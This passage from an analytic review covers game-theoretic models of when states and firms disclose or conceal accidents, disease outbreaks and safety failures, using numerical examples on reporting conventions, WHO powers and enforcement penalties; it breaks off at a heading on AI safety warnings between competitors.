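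The list of facilities leaves out nuclear weapons. The IAEA describes accidents connected with weapons and weapon tests as the only exception to the duty, and Article 3 lets states report them voluntarily. However, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) reads the five nuclear-weapon states' acceptance of the duty as implicitly including their military nuclear facilities. On that reading, the duty would cover a leak from a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs, but not a leak from a dropped bomb. The exception thus applies to the accidents from which rivals could infer the most closely guarded secrets. The Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) promised that November that China would voluntarily report other accidents that might have radiological effects across borders. The promise creates no legal duty, but it gives other states something to hold against China if it stays silent.

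Great powers are also hard to take to court. When they signed the Convention, the United States, the Soviet Union, China and France all declared that its procedures for arbitration and the International Court of Justice would not bind them. The penalty for concealment therefore has to come from other states, and the Convention's size makes that harder. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. Two states can credibly threaten to end a regime between them, but ending this one over a single concealment would punish 131 other states. Withholding warnings from the offender alone would endanger its population and its neighbours. The remaining penalty is disbelief, as in Sartori's theory.

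The record of how states have used the two conventions is hard to interpret. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that a number of events fell outside their strict scope, and that the IAEA developed practical arrangements for these, including a centre that receives messages around the clock about emergencies of any cause. The IAEA also runs exercises, such as one in May 2005 that simulated a serious accident at a Romanian power plant. These reveal faults in the channels, but states lose nothing by reporting honestly during an exercise.

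### When discovery comes late

The analysis so far covers only whether a rival discovers a hidden accident, but the timing of discovery also matters. In the simple reporting condition, a delay only postpones the penalty. At an annual discount factor of 0.98, ten years' delay reduces the penalty's present value by 18 percent. A delay weakens the incentive to report far more if the state keeps gaining from what it hides.

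Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms developing a dangerous technology, and suggest that their results might also apply to AI competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Both firms can agree to keep pace with safety research, each threatening to race if it sees the other race. But each sees the other's progress only after a lag, so a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

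Suppose racing raises a state's own gains at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, both states discount the future at 15 percent a year, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions then give the longest lag at which restraint can last.

| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows restraint |
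|---|---|
| Below 5% | None: restraint fails at any lag |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 7.5% | 6.3 years |
| 9% | 14 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

When the risk is low, a state does better by racing than by holding back, even if its rival would respond at once, and when the risk is high, it does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Detection matters at the risks in between. With a detection lag of three years, for example, a state would race at a risk of 6 percent and hold back at 7.5 percent. Both sides racing is still an equilibrium at every lag in this middle range, so restraint is only one possible outcome.

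The model contains no accident reports, but it shows what a state could gain by hiding an accident. If a leak would reveal a forbidden virus programme, hiding the leak lengthens the lag, so the state gains more years of undetected progress and also avoids a trade ban. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the firm. States would find this harder for the same security reasons that limit arms inspections. But the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so a government that also cares about its citizens' lives has more reason for restraint.

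### Too few accidents to learn from

Reputation gives states the least reason to report when accidents are rare, which is when warnings matter most. Suppose each of two states has an accident with probability p in any year, and a warning costs the sender C and is worth B to the receiver. The regime is then worth p(B − C) a year to each state, so V shrinks as accidents become rarer. With d at 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.98, the reporting condition sets a minimum for B.

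| Accidents in each state | A warning must be worth at least |
|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 1.4 times its cost to the sender |
| One in 100 years | 5 times |
| One in 1,000 years | 42 times |

A warning of a catastrophe may be worth 42 times its cost, since it could save most of a country's herds. But a catastrophe also raises C, because it brings harsher bans and exposes more failures, and it may shorten the government's horizon. If the discount factor falls to 0.9 because ministers expect to lose office, a warning must be worth 23 times its cost even for an accident that happens once a century.

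When accidents are rare, a state also has few chances to show its honesty, and its rival learns little about it. Suppose the rival thinks the state is equally likely to be one that reports every accident or one that hides every accident, and that the rival discovers a fifth of hidden accidents. If accidents happen in 10 percent of years, ten years with no reported or discovered accidents lower the rival's confidence in the state's honesty from 50 to 30 percent, because an honest state would probably have reported something by then. If accidents happen in 1 percent of years, ten such years lower it only to 48 percent.

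States can create more opportunities to show honesty by agreeing to report smaller events, such as minor leaks and near misses. These reports build trust only if they are somewhat embarrassing, since a hostile state would also file harmless ones. Even with such reports, when a new kind of accident first happens, neither state will have a record of honesty about anything comparable. A state's decision to warn will then depend mainly on the help it expects and the chance that others find out anyway.

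## From 2006: reporting disease outbreaks under threat of trade bans

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food, and the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism. Its health minister later said that "nothing compares to the loss of markets". Peru's experience gave other governments a reason not to report their own outbreaks.

An outbreak is much like an accident in that nobody chooses it, the government at home usually learns of it first, and it can cross a border. Malani and Laxminarayan studied the decision to report an outbreak in working papers from 2006 and 2007 and in a 2011 article. Most of the models covered so far began with firms or sellers, but their model was about states from the start. It is also the most developed account of how a state decides to report something like an accident.

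### From a positive test to a ban

In the 2007 version, a country first decides how much to spend on surveillance (tests that look for new infections). A small outbreak may then occur, and surveillance may or may not detect it. If a test is positive, the country can report it with proof or stay silent. After a report, the WHO sends medical aid, c, and trading partners impose sanctions, S. The outbreak then either dies out or grows into an epidemic that kills y people at home and others abroad. Aid lowers the probability of an epidemic from p1(0) to p1(c).

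A country that reports expects to lose p1(c)y + S, and one that stays silent expects to lose p1(0)y. It therefore reports if

S ≤ [p1(0) − p1(c)]y.

Suppose that p1(0) is 0.5, p1(c) is 0.2 and y is 100. Aid then saves 30 on average, so the country stays silent if sanctions cost it 40. The right-hand side is the help, H, in the baseline condition. The penalty, F, is missing because nobody in this version punishes a country for hiding an outbreak.

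The players cannot solve this problem by bargaining, because their threats and promises are not credible. The WHO might threaten to withhold aid from an uncooperative country, but once it knows where an outbreak is, it would rather stop the outbreak. Trading partners might promise mild sanctions, but after a report they want to protect themselves. They also choose heavier sanctions than would be best for everyone, because they count only their own share of the lost trade. Heavier sanctions save lives after a report by slowing the spread of the disease, but they make reports less likely. A longer relationship may help. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) studies an infinitely repeated version of a similar game and finds countries more willing to report truthfully than in a single round.

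### Bans on silent countries

Trading partners do not always wait for a report. Tests miss some outbreaks, so even an honest country's silence leaves some danger, and its partners may restrict trade just in case. Malani and Laxminarayan call these sanctions preemptive and write them as R. A silent country now expects to lose p1(0)y + R, and the condition for reporting becomes

S − R ≤ [p1(0) − p1(c)]y.

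If R is 15, a report adds only 25 to the sanctions the country faces anyway. Aid is worth 30, so the country reports, though it is worse off than if nobody had suspected an outbreak.

The 2007 paper gives examples of such sanctions. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries for fear of bird flu, before any outbreak among their birds. In 2003 American beef exports fell by 80 percent because of mad cow disease, though no person had caught it. The Vietnamese ban fits the model well, but the fall in beef exports fits only if the event to report is a human infection. If a government is instead deciding whether to report a sick cow, the lost exports are S.

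The gap between S and R also affects whether a country looks for outbreaks at all. Countries in the model cannot control an outbreak without foreign aid, so a positive test is worth only what they gain by reporting it. That gain is 5 per detected outbreak when R is 15 and 15 when R is 25, which makes surveillance three times as valuable. A country that gains nothing by reporting spends nothing on tests, though one with its own vaccine would still have a reason to test.

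A rule limiting trade bans can therefore encourage or discourage reporting, depending on which bans it reduces. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that the International Health Regulations, the agreement under which states report outbreaks to the WHO, require control measures to be no more restrictive than necessary. If such a rule halved all sanctions, the gap in the example would shrink from 25 to 12.5, and the country would report more readily. But a ban without evidence of an outbreak is the easiest kind to challenge. If the rule abolished only those bans, the gap would widen to 40, and the country would go back to hiding its outbreaks.

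### Tests and rumours

So far a positive test has always been right. Suppose instead that outbreaks occur with probability 0.1, and that the test detects 80 percent of them but gives a false alarm in 1 percent of cases without an outbreak. A positive test is then right 90 percent of the time. Since aid does no good after a false alarm, it saves 27 on average instead of 30.

Better tests also change the sanctions, because trading partners respond to what they infer from a report or from silence. In this example, they raise sanctions by about 6 whenever the chance of an epidemic doubles, and S is 40 and R is 15 with the original test. The table shows what happens if they expect the country to report every positive result.

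| | Extra sanctions after a report (S − R) | Average value of aid | Does reporting every positive test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 25 | 27 | Yes |
| Test that finds 95% of outbreaks | 37 | 27 | No |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 26 | 30 | Yes |
| Original test, with a rumour of an outbreak | 7 | 30 | Yes |
| Original test, with no rumour | 30 | 25 | No |

The more sensitive test makes silence so reassuring that R falls from 15 to about 3. The country then has much more to lose by reporting. In equilibrium it hides about 11 percent of positive results. If it hid them all, its silence would become suspicious again and R would rise. The WHO still hears of slightly more outbreaks, 85 percent instead of 80, because the test finds more. But since the country does equally well by reporting and by hiding, it gains nothing from a positive result and has no reason to pay for the test.

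Cutting false alarms works better here, because it hardly affects R and raises the value of aid. Malani and Laxminarayan note that health agencies had mostly asked instead for ways to find more infections. The WHO's manual on animal influenza and the American pandemic strategy repeatedly stressed this goal, and neither mentioned false alarms.

In the last two rows of the table, rumours follow half of all outbreaks and also arise in 5 percent of cases without one. When a rumour is circulating, the country reports, because silence would bring heavy sanctions anyway. When there is no rumour, silence looks safer than before, so the country has more reason to hide an outbreak. Rumours therefore lead countries to confirm outbreaks that people already suspect, but make unsuspected ones harder to learn about.

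In the 2007 draft, better tests could reduce reporting and even increase deaths. The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), makes the milder claim in its abstract that better tests "may not promote" disclosure, which agrees better with the example. The abstract keeps the result that sanctions based on suspicion encourage reporting. It also describes informal surveillance, including rumours, as less likely to discourage disclosure.

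Sanctions could also depend on when a country reports. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009), in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, describe a companion model in which sanctions proportional to the size of an outbreak when it is reported reward countries for finding it early. If an outbreak doubles every week and sanctions rise from 10 in the first week to 40 in the third, a country whose aid is worth 30 will report in the first week and might not in the third. In the same model, countries that can easily control an outbreak do less to prevent one. A state that could count on its neighbours for vaccine might likewise replace its laboratory filters less often.

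### Letting auditors in

A country with little risk of an outbreak would like its partners to know this, because they would then lower R. It cannot prove its low risk alone, since a government can fake negative tests. In the 2006 and 2007 drafts, Malani and Laxminarayan propose that the WHO offer to audit countries and publish their risk. The drawback for an audited country is that it can no longer hide a positive test.

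Suppose that sanctions after a report cost a country 40 and aid is worth 30, so each report leaves it 10 worse off. Trading partners also impose sanctions on countries that don't report, costing each one 10 times the chance that it has a hidden outbreak. Four countries face outbreak risks of 2, 10, 20 and 40 percent, and their partners know these figures but not which country has which. Without audits, none of the four reports. An audited country loses 10 times its own risk on average, partly through reports and partly through suspicion of outbreaks that its tests missed. An unaudited country loses 10 times the average risk among unaudited countries.

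| Countries without an audit | Loss for each | Countries that gain from an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 20% and 40% | 1.8 | 2% and 10%, which would lose 0.2 and 1 |
| 20% and 40% | 3 | 20%, which would lose 2 |
| 40% | 4 | None |

This is the unraveling argument again, with outbreak risk in place of a safety grade. An audit only has to show that an outbreak is unlikely, for instance by identifying where people and poultry live close together. False rumours also encourage audits, because a country under unfair suspicion gains more from one.

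A weak point of the proposal is that a country that would rather not report outbreaks would also rather not find them. If the auditors checked only its test results, it could stop testing. The auditors would have to run the tests themselves or make sure that someone did. The published abstract does not mention audits.

### Meningitis in 54 African countries

The meningitis study mentioned earlier is a rare test of whether S and H affect what governments report. Saudi Arabia introduced its 1988 vaccination rule after an outbreak among pilgrims on the Hajj. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease. A government that reported meningitis could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. From 1996 a country could get subsidised vaccine, but only by showing that weekly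 cases had passed a threshold.

Laxminarayan and colleagues followed reports from 54 African countries. After the Saudi rule, an additional 5.0 percent of countries stopped reporting any cases each year compared with the earlier trend, or between two and three countries a year. Once countries had to report cases to get vaccine, an additional 6.2 percent started reporting each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no similar changes. With measles as a control for general changes in reporting, the fall shrinks to 3.4 percent and becomes only weakly significant, while the rise grows slightly to 6.6 percent. The evidence that offering help increases reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that restrictions reduce it.

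Most of the fall came from countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Saudi officials would have doubted a country in the belt that suddenly reported no cases, but a country that had never reported many could stop reporting without attracting attention, as models of doubtful information predict.

Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that changes in the true number of outbreaks explain these results. If vaccinating pilgrims had prevented outbreaks, reports should have fallen just as much in the countries with the most cases, but they did not. Cheaper vaccine should also have reduced outbreaks after 1996, yet more countries reported them. A new standard method for reporting meningitis arrived with the vaccine and may explain part of the rise. But that method should have increased reporting most inside the meningitis belt, and the rise was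 larger outside it. The fall was also steeper in countries with Muslim populations, as one would expect from a rule about the Hajj, though the comparison group contains only six countries.

In 2008 Indonesia asked for access to vaccines in return for sharing samples of bird flu virus. A state that has had an accident may similarly withhold the details until its neighbours promise something in return, delaying the warning past the time when it would help most.

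Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, studied delay directly, using data on outbreaks that states reported between 1996 and 2014. Worsnop found evidence that unwillingness to report causes delays, as well as the poor surveillance that governments and aid agencies usually blame. Better laboratories alone may therefore not bring faster warnings. This agrees with Fearon's account of bargaining, in which hiding a temporary weakness benefits a state only until the weakness has passed.

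Resistance to reporting an outbreak may come from below the national government. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* is a study of field epidemiologists, one of whom described a town that did not want to declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourists. Others mentioned staff with no authority to report and politicians who feared for their credibility. The town alone would lose the tourists, but help from the WHO would go to the country as a whole.

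### When the WHO can publish without consent

States signed their first accord on cholera in the nineteenth century, but until 2005 the international health regulations required them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. According to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, states began revising the rules in 1995 because compliance had been poor during outbreaks of cholera in Peru, plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995. Progress was slow until SARS made the revision urgent in 2003. The 2005 regulations cover any health risk of urgent international concern. If the danger is great enough, they also allow the WHO to tell other states about an outbreak when the government concerned will not cooperate. Previously the WHO needed that government's consent, even if it had already learned of the outbreak from the press.

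In the working paper *Empowered by Information*, Ge (2025) models the effects of this change. The players are a country with an outbreak, the WHO and a group of powerful states such as the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The country and the WHO both know how severe the outbreak is. The country chooses whether to report it, and the WHO then chooses whether to make it public. Finally, the powerful states decide how much help to send and how strictly to close their borders.

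Their response depends on how closely their own economies and politics are tied to the country, which Ge measures with a number α from 0 to 1. Disruption in a closely tied country also hurts them, so they send it more help and restrict it less. If they are certain that the outbreak is severe, they choose

help = (1 + α)/γ and ban = (1 − α)/λ,

where γ and λ measure how expensive help and bans are for them. Suppose that a severe outbreak does harm of 1, γ is 4 and λ is 2.

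| Ties (α) | Help | Ban | Gain from reporting | If the WHO needs consent | If the WHO can publish freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.45 | −0.175 | Hides | Reports |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Reports | Reports |
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.425 | Reports | Reports |

With these numbers, countries with α below one-third lose by reporting. Before the reform, they could hide an outbreak without consequences. After the reform, the WHO would publish it anyway, and the help and the ban would follow. A country that had hidden the outbreak would also lose some reputation, so it does better to report first. In the baseline condition, the reform raised d almost to 1. It added no penalty for hiding beyond the small loss of reputation.

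The WHO must still be willing to publish. Publishing against a government's wishes harms the WHO politically, since the government may later refuse to admit investigators. In the example, the WHO would publicize an outbreak in the most isolated country if that harm were below 0.725, the combined effect that the help and the ban have on the disease. The reform reduced the harm by making publication part of the WHO's legal powers.

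Ge tests the prediction on the WHO's public notices, *Disease Outbreak News*, for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. A country counts as isolated if its votes in the UN General Assembly differ from those of the United States. After 2005, reports rose among countries isolated from the United States and its allies compared with others, but there was no similar rise among countries isolated from China or Russia. The increase was clearest for diseases that worry travellers, which are the most likely to lead to closed borders. Reports of diseases that routine vaccines prevent changed less.

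The number of notices is an imperfect measure of honesty, because after the reform the WHO could issue a notice without the government's help. Ge removed the notices that gave no sign of government cooperation, and the result held. The size of the effect is less certain, because the main estimate rises from 0.07 to 0.33 on a logarithmic scale once Ge allows for trends within each country. A general change in what states expected of one another might also explain part of the effect, since the WHO had already issued a global alert about SARS before the rules changed. The result still supports the central idea that a state has less reason to hide an outbreak that others can announce.

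Under the reform, an isolated country that used to hide its outbreaks faces closed borders and receives little help, while well-connected countries learn more without reporting more than they already did. Ge sees the same division in the talks after COVID-19, when the United States proposed giving the WHO stronger powers to share information and some African governments worried about border restrictions.

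### South Africa and Omicron

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Within days Britain, the United States, the European Union and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

In the model of Malani and Laxminarayan, South Africa had little reason to report the variant. Foreign aid could not contain it once it had reached other continents, so p1(0) − p1(c) was close to zero, while the sanctions, S, were large. But South Africa could not have hidden the variant for long. Scientists in Botswana and Hong Kong had found it in the same weeks, so the chance of detection, d, was close to 1, and South African scientists were used to publishing their sequences. The case shows that a state may report even when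 sanctions far outweigh help, but not that a state with a better chance of hiding an outbreak would do the same.

The model also assumes that sanctions slow a disease. *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre* argues that such measures often do little for public health and encourage governments to conceal outbreaks. Ge cites a review that found restrictions can work early in an outbreak. Both may be right, since a ban imposed after the virus has arrived protects nobody but still discourages governments from reporting the next outbreak.

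Talks began in 2022 on changing the regulations, which already required states to report serious events within 24 hours of detecting them. Drafts described by Think Global Health tried to address both weak surveillance and the fear of travel and trade restrictions. The amendments that states adopted in June 2024 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and promised fairer access to vaccines and other medical products. They came into force in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. In the model's terms, the amendments raise c more than they lower S. They did not set up the payments that Malani and Laxminarayan had suggested to compensate reporting countries for lost trade.

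### Trading partners and military rivals

A trading partner that closes its border also loses trade, as *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* points out, so it has a reason to reopen once the danger has passed. A rival that learns about a secret virus programme loses nothing by using that knowledge, and it cannot forget it. The inference cost, I, which the outbreak models leave out, therefore lacks the kind of natural limit that S has.

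In one respect, though, rivals may find it easier to warn each other, because many of them trade very little. If the neighbour in the cattle example already refuses all the sender's beef, R equals S and a warning loses no exports. That leaves an inference cost of 20 against help worth 15. Discovery would also do less damage, 70 instead of 100, because there is no beef trade to lose. The sender then warns once d reaches 0.07, compared with 0.35 before. This applies only if other countries do not ban the beef as well.

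Similarly, if a rival already assumes that a laboratory is developing weapons, a warning that seems to confirm it does little further harm. But a rival that acts on its suspicion may expand its own virus programme, whereas suspicious importers just buy their beef elsewhere. Trading partners can therefore raise R without making an outbreak more likely, while the same policy between military rivals could lead to more laboratories and more accidents.

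Help is also worth less between rivals. A government may refuse to let even the WHO's neutral doctors near a military site. If it can accept only half the aid in the first example, aid saves 15 instead of 30, and with S at 40 the country will report only if R is at least 25. Ge's model supports the same conclusion, because rivals are isolated from each other almost by definition and can expect more bans than help. An agency that can publish without a government's consent would therefore matter most between rivals, if it can find out what happened.

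Hospitals, farmers and journalists may notice a disease that has leaked from a laboratory, but they cannot see the broken filter that released it. A state could therefore report the sick cattle, accept the vaccine and blame wild deer. In the baseline example, the state loses 15 by doing this and 35 by telling the whole truth. The partial report is worth making once the chance that others would discover the disease reaches 0.15. The state's neighbours would know which herds to vaccinate but not that the same filter might fail again.

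## From 2016: when heavier penalties for silence produce more silence

In the baseline condition, H + dF ≥ S + I, a heavier penalty or a higher chance of discovery always makes a warning more attractive. The inspection games weakened that conclusion, because an inspector who can rely on a heavy penalty inspects less. In some models of firms with a legal duty to disclose, stricter enforcement instead leads firms to hide more.

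### Buyers who expect compensation

Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, added a penalty to the 1985 model in which buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has anything to hide. The seller owes the buyer damages if a hidden report comes to light. Dye found that raising either the damages or the chance of discovery can make the seller disclose less often.

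Suppose farmers sell cows worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Nine farmers in ten have a vet's report that proves what their cow is worth. The rest have no report and cannot prove it. Without a penalty, buyers pay 24 for a cow sold without a report, and farmers whose cows are worth less than 24 hide their reports.

Now a law makes the farmer repay the full overpayment if a hidden report is discovered, which happens half the time. If farmers behaved as before, 68 percent of those who showed no report would be hiding one, and their buyers would overpay by 12 on average. A buyer of a cow without a report could therefore expect about 4 in compensation, and competition among buyers would push the price of such a cow from 24 to 28. A farmer with a cow worth 26 used to show the report. Hiding it now brings 28 minus an expected 1 in damages, or 27, so this farmer hides it too.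 As more farmers hide their reports, the price rises further and settles at 30.

The damages fail to deter because they take back only part of the gain. A farmer who gains 10 by hiding a report expects to repay 5. Hiding becomes unprofitable only when expected damages exceed the whole gain, which here requires damages of more than twice the overpayment.

| Damages, as a multiple of the overpayment | Price without a report | Farmers with reports who hide them |
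|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24% |
| 1 | 30 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 36 | 36% |
| 1.8 | 42 | 42% |
| More than 2 | 50 | None |

Raising the chance of discovery has the same effect as raising the damages, because only their product matters. If farmers repay the overpayment once and three-quarters of hidden reports are discovered, the price is again 36.

In Dye's working-paper version, *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015), the seller can also improve the asset before the sale. Higher damages lead to more improvement, since a better asset is less likely to produce bad news that the seller would owe damages for hiding. By analogy, a state that owed damages for concealed leaks might hide more of them but maintain its filters better.

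### Who receives the penalty

In an earlier paper, *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, Dye (2013) distinguishes damages from other legal costs. In one example, an investor pays $50 for a share worth $30 and later receives $12 in damages. The firm owes damages on a quarter of its shares, which lowers the value of every share by $3, so the investor ends up with $39. The prospect of damages makes a silent firm's shares more attractive, but lawyers' fees make them less so, and in the model higher fees lead to more disclosure.

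The cattle market shows how much depends on the form of the penalty. As before, half of all hidden reports come to light.

| Penalty for a hidden report | Farmers with reports who hide them |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The overpayment, paid to the buyer | 30% |
| The overpayment, paid to the treasury | 24% |
| A flat 10, paid to the buyer | 22% |
| A flat 10, paid to the treasury | 19% |

Paying the buyer weakens every penalty in the table, but it increases concealment only when the payment rises with the buyer's loss. The flat fine persuades farmers whose cows are worth between 19 and 24 to show their reports, but those with the worst cows still hide theirs. A flat sanction could similarly lead states to disclose moderate accidents but hide disasters, unless disasters are easier to detect.

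Most penalties between states are sanctions or lost trust, which harm the concealer without compensating its neighbours. Dye's mechanism does not apply to these penalties, but it might apply to reparations. In the cattle-virus example, importers who banned the sender's beef on suspicion one time in five lowered the threshold for d from 0.35 to 0.29. Importers who expected full payment for any infected herds would have less to fear from a neighbour's silence and might stop imposing such bans. If they did, and reparations added 15 to F, the threshold would rise from 0.29 to 0.30. Reparations would have to exceed about 21 to increase disclosure, and at 40 they would lower the threshold to 0.25.

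This complicates the case for compensation in the models of repeated notification, where paying the other side has the advantage of destroying no value. Paying into a fund for countries with outbreaks would also destroy no value, and it would not make the neighbour less wary. Importers who doubt that a great power would pay will stay cautious anyway.

Dye's result also depends on courts eventually learning exactly what the seller knew. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski object to this assumption in *Damages and Materiality* (2024). It is even less likely to hold for states, since an investigator may prove that a filter failed in March without learning when the capital heard about it.

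In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's own model, managers receive news at random times between two compulsory reports. As long as managers disclose only news above a cut-off, higher damages raise the cut-off, as in Dye's model. But higher damages can also make managers switch to disclosing everything, and they switch earlier if the law penalises only the concealment of larger losses. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also describe a 2024 model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which managers lose reputation when a court finds that they hid something. This loss compensates nobody, and it leads managers to disclose the worst news. Lost reputation is probably the more relevant penalty for states, which expect to deal with each other for decades.

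### When silence becomes good news

A penalty for hiding bad news can change what observers infer from silence, even if it compensates nobody. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm that starts in good condition and may deteriorate at any time, with only its manager able to see the change. Proving that the firm is sound is costly, while admitting bad news costs nothing beyond the fall in the share price. Hidden bad news sometimes comes out anyway, and the manager then pays a penalty.

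Suppose a laboratory's containment breaks down permanently at a rate of 0.4 a year, and outsiders discover hidden breakdowns at a rate of 0.5 a year. Discovery brings a penalty of 1.2, on a scale where a rival's full confidence in the laboratory is worth 1 a year, so the expected penalty for hiding a breakdown is 0.6 a year. The rival's confidence falls from 1 as the silence lengthens. When it reaches 0.6, a state with a broken laboratory does equally well by admitting the breakdown or hiding it.

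The state cannot admit every breakdown at that point. If it did, the rival would take silence as proof that the laboratory was sound, the rival's confidence would jump back to 1, and the state would again do better by hiding breakdowns. In equilibrium, the state admits breakdowns at random, at a rate of 0.5 a year, which is just enough to hold the rival's confidence at 0.6.

With a penalty of 1.6, admissions would start at a confidence of 0.8 and their rate would rise to 1.5 a year. Better detection has a less consistent effect. With the penalty at 1.2, the admission rate falls from 0.35 to 0.32 as the discovery rate rises from 0.10 to 0.25, because outsiders who find more breakdowns themselves need fewer admissions to stay confident. But admissions begin sooner, after about four years of silence instead of six.

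The penalty reduces the disclosure of good news. Without it, a sound firm pays to prove its condition once its share price has fallen far enough. The penalty leads investors to treat silence as a sign that the firm is sound, so the firm can stay silent unless proof is cheap. Marinovic and Varas cite evidence that the risk of lawsuits discourages firms from announcing good news, though another explanation is that optimistic announcements attract lawsuits. For rival states, the model implies that those with safe laboratories would invite fewer inspectors once concealment became risky.

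More silence may suit the states themselves. If the penalty is heavy enough, the firm in the model does better than it would with no penalty, because it no longer pays for proof. A state whose laboratory holds military secrets could benefit in the same way from accepting a penalty for concealment, since its rival would then have some reason to take silence as a sign that no accident had occurred.

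Two extensions of the model allow more concealment. In the first, a firm's condition can recover, so managers wait longer before admitting bad news. A government may likewise wait to see whether an escaped virus dies out in the fields. The second adds a whistle-blower who chooses how hard to investigate. If investigation costs 5 for each 100 in expected reward, the whistle-blower starts only when the chance of hidden bad news reaches 5 percent. Some concealment therefore remains no matter how heavy the penalty is, as in the search for sick cattle.

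### Compliance by the worst laboratories

Franke and Simons (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion about enforcement in *Enforcement and disclosure*. In their model, firms worth less than a set standard must disclose their value. The further a firm falls below the standard, the more likely the authorities are to catch it if it hides. A firm caught hiding pays a fine, which the authorities keep, and loses its inflated valuation.

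Applied to laboratories, let q be the chance of catching the very worst one and ρ the fine as a multiple of what the state gained by hiding. Among grades that fall below the standard, the share that states report is

1 − 1 / [(1 + ρ)q],

counting from the worst. If q is 0.75 and ρ is 1, states report the worst third. Raising q by a third brings this to 50 percent, while raising ρ by a third brings it only to 43 percent. Detection works better because it exposes the state to both losses, the fine and the return to its true rating.

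Enforcement works here because the worst laboratories expect to lose more from hiding than they gain, whereas Dye's damages stay below that gain. States with laboratories just under the standard still hide their grades because they are hard to catch. A chance of discovery that rises with the severity of the problem fits accidents better than a constant one, because a large leak leaves more traces than a small one.

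Stricter enforcement again leads fewer strong firms to disclose voluntarily, because silent firms look better on average. In Franke and Simons's numerical illustration, the public learns the exact value of fewer firms, but its valuations become more accurate on average. A neighbour that mainly wants to know which laboratories are dangerous should accept that trade-off.

### Governments that stop testing

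All these models take what the sender knows as given. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) let a firm decide whether to test its product. They had in mind drug trials such as those of Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after failing to warn of its dangers.

Suppose half of all laboratories are safe, a test has a four in five chance of showing whether a laboratory is safe, and a government's payoff is its rival's estimate of the chance that its laboratory is safe. If governments can hide bad results, the rival expects them to test and publish only good results, so its estimate after silence is 0.17. A government that tests gets 0.5 on average, and one that skips the test gets 0.17, so testing raises its average payoff by 0.33.

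If enforcement ensures that governments publish every bad result, silence no longer suggests a hidden one, and the rival's estimate after silence is 0.5. The estimate then averages 0.5 whether or not a government tests, so no government will pay for a test. Governments still have some reason to test if their payoff rises faster than the rival's confidence, for instance when partners share valuable technology only with laboratories they fully trust.

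Inspections also have what Dahm and colleagues call a confidence effect. When inspectors are good at finding problems, a laboratory that passes looks safer, so a government hiding a bad result gains more if the inspectors miss it. Better detection may therefore require a larger fine. In one of their examples, the fine needed for full honesty rises by 16 percent when the chance of detection goes from 50 to 80 percent. But at any given chance of detection, a larger fine never increases concealment in their model, because the fine does not compensate anyone.

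Tolerating some concealment can therefore be better than eliminating it. Dahm and colleagues construct a case with two markets in which a policy that lets one firm hide bad results yields total welfare of 1,227. A slightly stricter policy ends the concealment, but the firm then stops testing and total welfare falls to 933. They do not estimate how often this happens.

A government has more reason to test than the firm in this model, because a test lets it repair a filter before the virus reaches its own herds. The danger is greatest when a test would mainly inform others or when the harm would fall mostly abroad.

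### What stricter enforcement does to disclosure

In the table, "more" and "less" refer to the admission of bad news unless an entry says otherwise.

| Condition | Better detection | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty, paid to a third party or to nobody | More | More |
| Penalty proportional to the gain from hiding and smaller on average, paid to a third party | No change | No change |
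| The same penalty, paid to the deceived party | Less | Less |
| Penalty larger on average than the gain from hiding | Full disclosure by informed senders | Full disclosure by informed senders |
| Worse news is easier to detect, and the authorities keep the fine | More, but less proof of good safety | More, by a smaller amount; less proof of good safety |
| Hidden bad news surfaces over time, and proof of safety is costly | Admissions start sooner; their rate falls, then rises | More, but less proof of good safety |
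| The rival chooses how often to search, at a constant cost per search | More, if searches become cheaper | No change |
| Accidents are too rare to justify a search | No change, unless searches become cheap enough to be worthwhile | No change |
| The sender chooses whether to test | More or less, and often fewer tests | More, but fewer tests while some concealment remains |

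## From 2023: AI safety warnings that reveal progress to a competitor

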